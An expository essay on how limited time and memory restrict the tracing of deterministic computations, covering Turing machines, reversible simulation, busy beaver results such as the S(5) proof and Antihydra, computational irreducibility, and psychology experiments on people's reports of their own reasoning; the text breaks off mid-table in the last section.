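# How limited time and memory restrict the tracing of computations that are traceable in principle

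## What it takes to trace a computation

A computation is deterministic when its rules, applied to its present state, allow exactly one next state. Long division is deterministic, and so is an ordinary computer program once its inputs and source of random numbers are fixed. Tracing such a computation means working out its states in order from the start. Programmers do this to find faults, and auditors and courts sometimes want a trace when software has made a decision about a person. Determinism guarantees a single sequence of states but doesn't limit its length. The sequence can be too long to write down, or too long for anyone to read even if it can be written down. Someone who reads all of it may still not understand why the computation ended as it did. Computer scientists measure these limits in steps and units of memory, and philosophers of science discuss them as "epistemic opacity".

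### A person with pencil and paper

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, analysed how a person, whom he called the "computer", computes a number by hand with a pencil and a strip of paper ruled into squares. He supposed that this person can take in only a limited number of squares at one moment and has only finitely many "states of mind". Nobody can see at a glance, for example, whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Similarly, if there were infinitely many states of mind, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. In one simple operation the person changes at most one symbol, or shifts attention to a square within a fixed distance of those already in view, and may also enter a new state of mind. The symbols in view and the present state of mind determine the next operation.

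Turing then described a machine to do this person's work. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and scanned symbol, a table lists what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters. Turing allowed only finitely many states because human memory "is necessarily limited". Limited memory was therefore part of the theory of computation from the beginning, and there it makes tracing easier, because a worker who can hold little in mind has to take steps small enough for another equally limited worker to follow.

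One well-known machine has a trace short enough to print in full. It has two states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 (which counts as blank) and 1. Heeringa (2007), in *Busy Beaver Notes*, gives its table:

| | In state A | In state B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 0 | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to A |
| Reads 1 | write 1, move left, go to B | write 1, halt |

This is the two-state "busy beaver". Of all the two-state, two-symbol machines that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, none leaves more 1s behind. Rado and Lin settled the two-state case in 1963, according to the historical survey *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009): the most 1s is four and the most steps is six. The machine uses only four squares of its tape. With those squares numbered from left to right, it starts on square 3, and the whole run looks like this:

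| Configuration | State | Square scanned | Tape | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 3 | 0 0 0 0 | reads 0: writes 1, moves right, enters B |
| 1 | B | 4 | 0 0 1 0 | reads 0: writes 1, moves left, enters A |
| 2 | A | 3 | 0 0 1 1 | reads 1: writes 1, moves left, enters B |
| 3 | B | 2 | 0 0 1 1 | reads 0: writes 1, moves left, enters A |
| 4 | A | 1 | 0 1 1 1 | reads 0: writes 1, moves right, enters B |
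| 5 | B | 2 | 1 1 1 1 | reads 1: writes 1, halts |
| 6 | halted | 2 | 1 1 1 1 | nothing |

Each row is a configuration, the complete state of the machine at one moment: its tape contents, internal state and head position. The trace is the sequence of all the rows.

Calling a deterministic computation traceable in principle means that each configuration determines the next. If $C_t$ is the configuration after $t$ steps, the table defines a function $f$ with $C_{t+1} = f(C_t)$ for as long as the machine runs. Each step can therefore be checked separately. To check whether configuration 5 follows from configuration 4, a reader looks up one entry of the table and confirms that no other square has changed. The reader doesn't need configurations 0 to 3, so a large group of people could divide the checking of a long trace among themselves.

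People organised calculation this way long before electronic machines. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser recalls the mathematical tables that Prony's human computers produced during the French Revolution. Each of them needed to understand only one step, while a master mathematician could survey the whole calculation. This arrangement, which Charles Babbage took as a template for his calculating engine, depended on the whole staying small enough for one mathematician to survey.

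### Storing, replaying and running backwards

A run that takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ squares of memory has a full trace of about $T \times S$ entries, so a million steps on a thousand squares produce a billion entries. Even small programs can run for that many steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports that the longest-running five-state busy beaver halts after 47,176,870 steps. Most of the billion entries repeat the entry from the previous step, since each step changes at most one square. Logging only the changes takes about a million entries, but reconstructing configuration 700,000 then requires applying 700,000 changes to the starting tape.

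The usual compromise is to store occasional configurations as checkpoints and replay the machine from the nearest earlier one. Storing every thousandth configuration of the million-step run takes up about a million entries instead of a billion, and recovering any step requires replaying at most a thousand steps. In general, $k$ evenly spaced checkpoints take up $k \times S$ entries and leave gaps of $T/k$ steps, so ten times the storage cuts the longest replay to a tenth. Turing's paper already contains the idea. His human computer may break off, "go away and forget all about it", and resume later, provided he leaves a note of instructions, which together with the symbols on the tape determines everything that follows.

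Replay works only if the record includes everything that influenced the run. Turing set aside what he called choice machines, which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes a decision. Replaying one also requires a list of those decisions. Physical events can affect a run too. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes balloon-borne telescopes in which cosmic rays flip bits and corrupt the data. A replay on the ground that used only the program and its inputs would not reproduce the fault.

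Tracing a computation backwards is harder than tracing it forwards, because an ordinary machine destroys information whenever it overwrites a symbol. Configuration 5 in the table above has two possible predecessors. The machine might have been in state A on square 1 with the tape at 0 1 1 1, as it actually was, or in state A on square 3 with the tape already at 1 1 1 1. Both lead to state B on square 2 with four 1s, so a person who has only configuration 5 can't tell which came before.

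In a reversible computation every configuration has at most one predecessor, so the whole history can be recovered from the last configuration. A machine can compute reversibly by logging the information each step erases, but the log grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$. In 1989 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, a reversible machine can simulate an ordinary computation of $T$ steps and $S$ squares in time of order $T^{1+\varepsilon}$ and space of order $S \log T$.

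Bennett's method uses checkpoints. The machine runs to the midpoint of the computation and stores the configuration there, runs on to the end and stores that configuration, and then runs the first half in reverse to clear the midpoint from memory. This takes three half-length runs instead of two. The method divides each half recursively in the same way, so doubling the length of the computation triples the work but requires storing only about one more configuration. For a computation of $T$ steps, time therefore grows as $T^{\log_2 3}$, roughly $T^{1.585}$. Dividing each stretch into more than two parts brings the exponent closer to 1 but requires more checkpoints.

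*Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, by Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi, compares Bennett's method with one by Lange, McKenzie and Tapp that needs almost no extra space but takes exponential time. It proves that there are also methods in between, which take less than exponential time and use less than the square of the original space. Bennett's method can need the full square when $T$ is very large. A computation's history can therefore be recovered without being stored, but using less storage takes more time.

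### When the tape runs out

The tape in Turing's machines is endless, which matters for questions about what a machine will eventually do. Turing proved that no general process can tell, for every machine, whether it will keep printing the digits of its number forever. The better-known modern version of this result is about whether a machine ever halts.

Every physical computer has finite memory, and the impossibility does not apply to finite machines. Let $n be the number of bits in the processor and memory that affect the run. There are $2^n$ possible configurations, so a machine that has made $2^n$ steps without halting must have repeated one. Because the machine is deterministic, it will then repeat the same steps forever. Running it for $2^n$ steps is therefore enough to find out whether it halts. Other questions about the run are also decidable, because the run is a finite list of configurations,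 possibly ending in a stretch that repeats forever.

One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows $2^{8192}$ configurations, or about $10^{2466}$. A machine that had performed $10^{18}$ steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{36}$ steps. The obstacle is time rather than memory, since a counter large enough to tell when to stop would fit into roughly one more kilobyte. The question is decidable, but answering it for a particular kilobyte can still be impractical unless the program's structure offers a shortcut. Often it does. For example, nobody has to run a program that counts to a billion and stops to see that it will halt. But a shortcut isn't guaranteed, and for NP-hard problems nobody knows one that stays fast in every case.

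### Four tasks that share one word

*Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (Grünke, 2022) calls such methods opaque when the causal relationship between input and outcome is "not traceable". "Traceable" can refer to at least four different tasks, which differ in how much time and memory they need.

Recording a computation means keeping its configurations, or enough of them to regenerate the rest. Checking it means confirming that every step followed the rules. This takes no understanding, and a simple program can do it, but the program has to check all $T$ steps unless someone finds a cleverer method.

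Explaining a run means giving an account of why it ended as it did that is short enough for its reader. The two-state machine's run has such an account. The machine turns every 0 it reads into a 1 and halts the first time it reads a 1 in state B, and on a blank tape it reads four 0s before that happens. But other runs may not have a short account, and a complete record doesn't provide one. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

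The six-step trace doesn't show whether the two-state machine halts on every starting tape. If the starting square holds a 1 and the squares to its left alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, the machine reads every 1 in state A and every 0 in state B, and moves left forever. One can discover this by studying the machine's table, but someone who collected traces only from tapes with finitely many 1s would see the machine halt every time. One could run a finite machine on every input, but each extra bit of input doubles the number of runs.

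### Opaque to whom

The philosopher of science Humphreys introduced the vocabulary that most of this literature uses. By his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Essential opacity doesn't depend on the time, since waiting doesn't change what the agent is able to know. What counts as relevant also varies. Mathematicians, for example, may disagree about whether a step of a proof is part of the justification or too trivial to mention. Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people, because no human can examine and justify every element of them.

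Humphreys attributed the difficulty of tracing a computation partly to speed, but Creel disagrees. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but anyone competent can review the code and logs afterwards. Creel attributes the difficulty to size instead. The path of execution "can always be traced", but stepping through a long or complex program could take more than a human lifetime. A person who checked one step a second, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 95 years to check the billion steps that an ordinary processor executes in a second or less.

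Creel also doubts that a person who somehow finished the job would have what they wanted, and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge they might want. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Climate models often lack it because their programmers have added many local fixes that make the models work but have no theoretical justification. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey discovered how little of this they had when they compared two standard software packages' results for the same function and found coding errors unknown to their field. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. It would expose the flipped bits in the balloon telescopes.

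According to Creel, a system can have any of the three kinds of transparency without the others. A perfect trace provides much of what run transparency requires but may contribute nothing to the other two. In a small neural network, for example, a person with the input and the connection weights can follow every artificial neuron's response and still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. One traced path also reveals little about a whole program, since it might lead straight to an error message. Creel argues that because the possible inputs are unlimited, predicting a program's behaviour requires a model of how its parts work together, which a collection of traced paths cannot replace. This seems right to me for questions about all inputs, though it understates how useful a single trace is to someone who only needs to know what went wrong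 in one run.

Some kinds of opacity would remain even with more time and memory. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif distinguishes opacity caused by intractability from opacity caused by the universality of computation. A computation is intractable for its observers when they understand each element but cannot follow the interactions, because there are too many or they are too tangled. Reducing that complexity also reduces the opacity. Universality causes opacity because the same few elementary operations can model the weather, a chess game or a payroll, so no single operation carries information about what the program represents. Greif compares these operations to the letters of an alphabet, which mean nothing singly, whereas one brush stroke in a picture may already stand for something. The two-state machine has the same problem. Its four 1s might represent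 the number four, four lit pixels, or nothing, and someone has to supply the interpretation because it can't be determined from the trace.

Both of Humphreys's definitions make opacity relative to an agent. One objection is that if a process can be opaque to one person and transparent to another, opacity seems to be a fact about our short lives and small memories, not about the machine. Greif accepts and defends the view that opacity is a relation. Agents differ in what they know and what they want to find out, and Greif considers opacity essential to the extent that an agent cannot realistically overcome its real-world limits.

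The length of a run, the memory it uses and the existence of a shortcut don't depend on who is looking, just as a load weighs the same whether a person fails to lift it or a crane lifts it easily. The objection does, however, rule out calling a system opaque without saying to whom. It also fits the fact that opacity can end while the model stays the same. Humphreys remarks that if mathematicians found exact solutions for a model that now needs brute computation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

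In another essay, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser leaves open whether a process is opaque by nature or only because examining it takes too much time and effort. But he does require that the person responsible for a decision be able to survey the steps in a timely manner. By that standard, if a trace takes a year to read, the process is opaque to an official who has a week.

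## Busy beaver machines: short programs whose runs cannot be written down

The two-state busy beaver's six steps are the record for its size, and in 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked what the record is for any number of states. His S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. Five values are known: S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21, S(4) = 107 and S(5) = 47,176,870.

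No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, a person could find out whether any n-state machine halts by computing S(n) and running the machine for that many steps. If the machine was still running, it would never halt, because every halting machine of that size would have stopped by then. Turing's result rules out such a procedure, even for machines that start on a blank tape.

Mathematicians can still try to prove individual values, but larger machines can encode hard mathematical problems. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* describes a 25-state machine that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for S(25) steps. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard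 set of axioms for set theory. By a theorem of Gödel's, if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever, so it cannot prove the value of S(748) either.

### Forty-seven million steps in fifteen lines

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state champion in 1989. Its whole program is this table:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
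| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | write 1, halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

Checking the run at one step a second, eight hours a day, would take about four and a half years. But the machine keeps coming back to the same kind of tape: one solid block of n 1s, blanks everywhere else, and the head in state A on the 0 just to the left of the block. The blank starting tape is the case n = 0. Michael Buro showed in 1990 what happens between two such moments, and Michel (2004), in *Behavior of busy beavers*, gives the same three rules:

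| Length of the block | What it becomes | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| 3k | 5k + 6 | 5k² + 19k + 15 |
| 3k + 1 | 5k + 9 | 5k² + 25k + 27 |
| 3k + 2 | the machine halts | 6k + 12 |

BusyBeaverWiki's *5-state busy beaver winner* derives these rules from the program. The halting rule is the easiest to follow. The machine writes a 1 on its starting square, crosses the block in state B without changing it, and writes three more 1s beyond the far end. This takes n + 4 steps and leaves the head on the second-to-last 1. The machine then moves left through states A, C and E, turning a 111 into a 001 every three steps. The run of 1s from the head leftwards has length n + 3. If n = 3k + 2, this run contains k + 1 complete groups and two leftover 1s. The groups take 3k + 3 steps. The machine then reads the leftover 1s in states A and C, reaches a 0 in state E, and halts, taking three more steps. The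 total is (3k + 6) + (3k + 3) + 3 = 6k + 12.

With any other remainder, the machine never reads a 0 in state E. It moves back through the groups of 001, and each group adds five 1s to a new block, which gives the 5k. The sweeps across that block get longer as it grows, so the number of steps grows with k².

Starting from 0, the whole run goes like this:

| Block length | Form | Steps until the next line |
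|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 3 × 2 | 73 |
| 16 | 3 × 5 + 1 | 277 |
| 34 | 3 × 11 + 1 | 907 |
| 64 | 3 × 21 + 1 | 2,757 |
| 114 | 3 × 38 | 7,957 |
| 196 | 3 × 65 + 1 | 22,777 |
| 334 | 3 × 111 + 1 | 64,407 |
| 564 | 3 × 188 | 180,307 |
| 946 | 3 × 315 + 1 | 504,027 |
| 1,584 | 3 × 528 | 1,403,967 |
| 2,646 | 3 × 882 | 3,906,393 |
| 4,416 | 3 × 1,472 | 10,861,903 |
| 7,366 | 3 × 2,455 + 1 | 30,196,527 |
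| 12,284 | 3 × 4,094 + 2 | 24,576, then halts |

The fifteen step counts add up to 47,176,870. The machine halts at 12,284 because that is the first block length in the table that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. It is less clear why this took so long. If the remainders were random, fourteen in a row without a 2 would turn up about once in 290 tries. Since the champion runs the longest of tens of millions of halting machines, there may be no better explanation than luck and selection.

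### Proving that the other machines never halt

The champion's run shows only that S(5) is at least 47,176,870. Proving equality also requires showing that every five-state machine still running after that many steps will run forever, which no finite trace can show directly. In 2022 Tristan Stérin, a computer science graduate student, started an online collaboration to find a proof. A contributor known only as mxdys finished it in 2024 in Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof).

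There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables. The proof starts from an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it, so it checks together all tables that differ only in unused entries. It also drops most renamed and mirrored copies, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. Of these, 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 don't.

The proof sorts them mainly with deciders, which are programs that examine a machine and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". The simplest kind looks for loops and settles about 95% of the machines that never halt. Most of the others enclose the run in a simpler set of configurations. The set must contain the starting configuration and the successor of every configuration in it, but no halting configuration. The machine can then never leave the set, so it never halts.

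One of these deciders stores only the state, the scanned symbol and a few symbols on either side, say three. Suppose the machine is in state B on a 0, with 011 to its left and 100 to its right, and its rule is to write 1, move right and enter C. The machine is then in state C on a 1, with 111 to its left. To its right are 00 and a third symbol that the decider has not stored. The decider looks up which strings beginning with 00 it has already recorded on that side. If it has recorded 000 and 001, it adds both resulting views to its collection. A five-state machine has only 5 × 2 × 8 × 8 = 640 such views, so the decider eventually runs out of new ones. If none of the collected views leads to a halt, the machine runs forever.

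The collection may include views that never occur in the real run. These spurious views can't produce a false proof, because the collection also contains every view that does occur, but they can produce an "unknown" result if one of them leads to a halt. Versions of this decider settled about six million machines.

None of the deciders could settle thirteen machines, so each needed its own proof. One is Skelet #1, which a program by Georgi Georgiev (nicknamed "Skelet") had left undecided in 2003. It settles into a pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, and the pattern then repeats every 8,468,569,863 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need more than 10^16 times the age of the universe to reach that pattern. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the pattern by simulating many steps at a time, and Maja Kądziołka then proved the result in Coq.

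Allen Brady's 1983 proof that S(4) = 107 depended partly on his own reading of printouts. His programs left some machines undecided, and he went through voluminous printouts of their histories until he had established "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. Another mathematician could repeat the reading but had no quick way to check Brady's judgement. The Coq proof confirms his value using deciders alone. Brady also predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove S(5) = 47,176,870. The proof came 34 years later and now also exists in a second proof assistant, Lean. According to the July edition of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude to translate the proofs for all but two of the machines, and the last one followed on 25 July.

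### A run too long for any record

With six states, the step counts become too large for ordinary notation, so busy beaver researchers use Donald Knuth's arrows. One arrow means exponentiation, so 2↑4 = 2^4 = 16. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 2↑↑4 = 2^(2^(2^2)) = 65,536. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 2↑↑↑3 = 2↑↑(2↑↑2) = 2↑↑4, which is also 65,536. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* notes that 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and that 10↑↑4 has far more digits than the universe has atoms.

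In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is an exponential tower of 2s whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 2s. No physical medium could hold the trace. Checkpoints wouldn't help, because even with one for every atom in the universe, the gaps between them would be too long to replay. The final tape also has too many 1s to write out square by square.

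Accelerated simulation nevertheless shows that the machine halts. An accelerated simulator stores a long stretch of tape as a pattern and a count, such as "111, b times". It proves by induction how a series of sweeps changes the counts, then applies the result in one operation. The rules for the five-state champion multiply the block length by roughly 5/3. In Kropitz's six-state machine of 2022, which held the record until 2025, a single rule turns a length n into roughly 3^(n/4). Its first lengths are 5, 35 and 88,574, and the next has more than 10,000 digits.

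BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB1RA_1RC1RZ_1LD0RF_1RA0LE_0LD1RC_1RA0RE*, named after the machine's table, gives mxdys's rules for the present champion. The rules describe the tape with five numbers. One is a countdown and another is a phase, which cycles from 2 to 1 to 0 and back to 2. Each application of a rule lowers the countdown by one, advances the phase, and replaces a third number, b, with 2^b − 1. If the countdown reaches 0 in phase 1, the machine resets the countdown to a vastly larger number and starts again in phase 2. If it reaches 0 in phase 0, the machine halts.

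The first countdown starts at 7 in phase 2 and therefore ends in phase 1. The second starts at 31 × 2^a − 1, where a is another of the five numbers and is by then already too large to write out. But the remainder when this starting number is divided by 3 is enough to determine how the countdown ends. A remainder of 1 leads to phase 1 and a remainder of 2 to phase 0. Powers of 2 leave a remainder of 2 when the exponent is odd and 1 when it is even, so it matters only whether a is odd or even. Tracking which numbers are odd and which are even through the first seven rule applications shows that a is odd. The second countdown's starting number therefore leaves a remainder of 1, and the machine begins a third countdown. The same method shows that the third starts at one less than a multiple of 3, so it ends in phase 0 and the machine halts.

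Nobody could list all the rule applications either, because the second countdown alone has too many. The argument therefore needs another rule that describes how a whole countdown changes the five numbers. Although nobody can record the run, the reason it halts can be explained in a paragraph. There is also a proof in Rocq (formerly Coq) that the machine halts.

### Antihydra

Antihydra is another six-state machine, and it too has rules that skip most of its steps. They reduce its run to a sequence that starts at 8, in which each term is one and a half times the term before, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. A counter starts at 0 and goes up by two for every even term and down by one for every odd term. The machine halts if it reaches an odd term when the counter is at 0, which happens if the odd terms ever number more than twice the even ones.

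If odd and even terms were equally likely, the counter would rise by half a unit per term on average. Such a random walk has a probability of (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, of ever dropping one unit below its current height. The collaboration estimates Antihydra's chance of halting as this number to the power 1,073,720,885, because the counter has already passed a billion. That chance is smaller than 10^−224,000,000.

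But the sequence isn't random, so a probability calculated as if it were is not a proof. For some other machines, poor models of this sort predicted that the machine would certainly halt, and a proof later showed that it runs forever. A proof for Antihydra would have to establish limits on the order of odd and even terms over an infinite sequence. This problem resembles the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture, that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1.

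Antihydra is one of 608 six-state machines still undecided on 30 October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. This figure counts each group of equivalent machines once; counted individually, there are 1,303. The list had 964 machines on 8 September and 797 on 30 September, and the September edition of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) cites the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor in that month's progress. AI systems have helped with a substantial share of the six-state machines, especially the last thousand, by finding arguments and writing computer-checked proofs. This help is new, as the Coq proof for five states was written without even AI code completion.

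The easier machines are decided first, so the falling number of undecided machines is weak evidence of when Antihydra will be decided. The collaboration has predicted that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), knowing that Brady, and Radó before him, had been similarly pessimistic. In 1963 Radó called even the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present".

### Does a shortcut always exist?

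Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to work through it in full detail. Astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules, but Wolfram claims that some processes allow no such shortcut. His book gives examples but no exact definition, as Krumm and Müller explain in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021). Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one, calling a function f irreducible if every efficient machine that computes f(n) essentially has to compute f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1) as well. Krumm and Müller consider it unclear how many functions meet this condition.

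The five-state champion's run is reducible, at least in Wolfram's informal sense. One can find its configuration after 40 million steps by first adding up the first thirteen lines of the table, which end at step 16,955,767 with a block of 7,366 1s. The lengths of the sweeps can then be used to locate step 40 million within the fourteenth line.

Antihydra is a better candidate for irreducibility, since its rules give no way to jump ahead in the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27. But proving that no shortcut exists would require ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Skelet #1 stayed undecided for about twenty years before anyone found its loop.

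Krumm and Müller describe an argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd, based on work by Hartmanis and Stearns, that any general method for predicting what a machine will decide within T steps must take longer than T steps for some machines. This theorem concerns methods that work for all machines, so it doesn't show that Antihydra is a hard case. A fast program always exists for a single yes-or-no question about one machine. For Antihydra, either a program that prints "halts" or one that prints "never halts" is correct, but mathematicians haven't proved which.

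Such a proof might not need a way to jump ahead. The deciders don't need to predict a machine's configuration at any particular step to prove that it runs forever. Similarly, someone might prove that Antihydra's odd terms never outnumber its even terms by more than two to one and still have no quick way to tell whether the trillionth term is odd.

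## People explaining their own choices

People who want to know how they reached a decision have no program to run again, whereas the whole program of the Turing machine Antihydra fits on one line, and anyone can rerun it to see what it did at an early step. People also can't return to the same state of mind, because they now remember having decided. They have to rely on what they noticed at the time and still remember, and psychologists have found that people often fill the gaps without realising it.

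### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and, pretending to run a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality.

| Position | Share who chose it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 12% | 6 |
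| Second | 17% | 9 |
| Third | 31% | 16 |
| Rightmost | 40% | 21 |

*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, quotes these percentages from a 1978 report by the same two psychologists. With 52 people, only the head counts in the last column match them. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in seventy tries. Yet when the interviewers asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

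Some of them were probably right that position hadn't affected their choice. Of the 21 people who chose the rightmost pair, about 13 would have chosen it without any effect of position, and nobody can tell which ones. The experimenters didn't fully understand the effect either. They had found it by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments, and could only suggest that shoppers tend to hold off on choosing the first things they see. Later studies have found a preference for the middle in some settings and for the right in others. In one study that Nakajima and colleagues describe, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led people to pick items off a shelf with the other hand. Those using the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left took 63% from the leftmost.

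In one experiment, students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. People also made the opposite mistake. When a power saw ran in the hall outside during a film, 55% of viewers said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect.

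Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour usually judge what would be a plausible cause, rather than look back at the process that produced it. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there has probably considered why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked only that no one they strongly disliked was at this one. Such an explanation can still be correct, but only as a stranger's guess can be.

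Researchers can test this theory by checking whether outsiders explain a person's judgements as accurately as the person does. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long job application and judged the applicant. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how each detail had affected their judgements. Other women, the outsiders, predicted the effects from one-line descriptions of the details. For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' predictions had a correlation of 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their reports had a correlation of −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness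 only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

The experimenters acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The studies also couldn't show that accurate reports are impossible. To show that, the experimenters would have had to alert people beforehand and interrupt them while they were deciding.

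### The wrong photograph

The stocking experiment reveals an error in a group but can't identify the people who made it. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a method that can. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other face. The picture was out of sight for about two seconds.

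Two people saw how the trick worked, which left 118 people and 354 swaps. Participants noticed only 46 of these (13%) at the time. Including swaps they identified afterwards, even alongside wrong guesses, raised the figure to at most 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

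After the pictures were swapped, many participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some reasons fitted only the face they had rejected, so these reasons can't have been memories of the decision. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman said it was because of her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, so some trace of it had survived. A participant might mention a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Still other reasons were too general to tie to either face. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones given without a swap.

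The ratings show that a listener can't recognise an invented reason by how it sounds, but they don't show how many ordinary reasons are invented. So it doesn't follow that people make up most of their ordinary explanations too, a radical reading of the result that Johansson and colleagues mention. The participants also had no cause for suspicion, and the experimenters had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps at once if they had been asked to look for them.

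The same trick works with jam and tea as well as photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), people tasted or smelled their supposed choice again while explaining it. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### What short-term memory leaves to report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) approached these errors by asking what people have in memory when they report. In their model, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, as a small number of familiar patterns called chunks. They tentatively put the number at four, and the usual estimate is still three to five. Each chunk can contain a lot of information. Most people can repeat about seven digits, but one student, a runner, reached 80 after twenty months of practice. He had learned to group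 digits into familiar units, remembering 3, 5, 1 as 3 minutes 51 seconds, close to the world record for the mile.

People can report a chunk of information while it is in short-term memory. When their attention moves on, new chunks displace the old ones, only some of which reach long-term memory. Storing a new combination of chunks there takes about eight to ten seconds, so people soon lose much of a quick train of thought.

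Other steps never enter short-term memory. Recognising a familiar pattern may take a twentieth to a tenth of a second, and only the result enters short-term memory. Someone who has just recalled their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they did it. Practice has a similar effect. A child who is learning to add 3 and 4 may count on fingers, but an adult thinks of 7 without noticing any steps. Ericsson and Simon compare practised skills to a compiled program, which runs faster than one that a computer interprets line by line. Practice typically makes a process about ten times as fast, but its intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory. For the same reason, people's reports leave out anything the brain does in parallel, outside their attention.

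The best time to ask is therefore during the task. In a think-aloud study, people say whatever is on their mind as they work, without trying to explain it. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give some typical fragments from someone multiplying 24 by 36 mentally. The fragments are easy to expand into steps, but there are two ways to do it:

| Said aloud | With 36 as the top number | With 24 as the top number |
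|---|---|---|
| "carry the 2" | 4 × 6 = 24 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| "fourteen" | 4 × 3 + 2 = 14 | 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 |
| "one forty four" | 4 × 36 = 144 | 6 × 24 = 144 |
| "let's see" | turns to the 2 in 24 | turns to the 3 in 36 |
| "seven twenty" | 20 × 36 = 720 | 30 × 24 = 720 |

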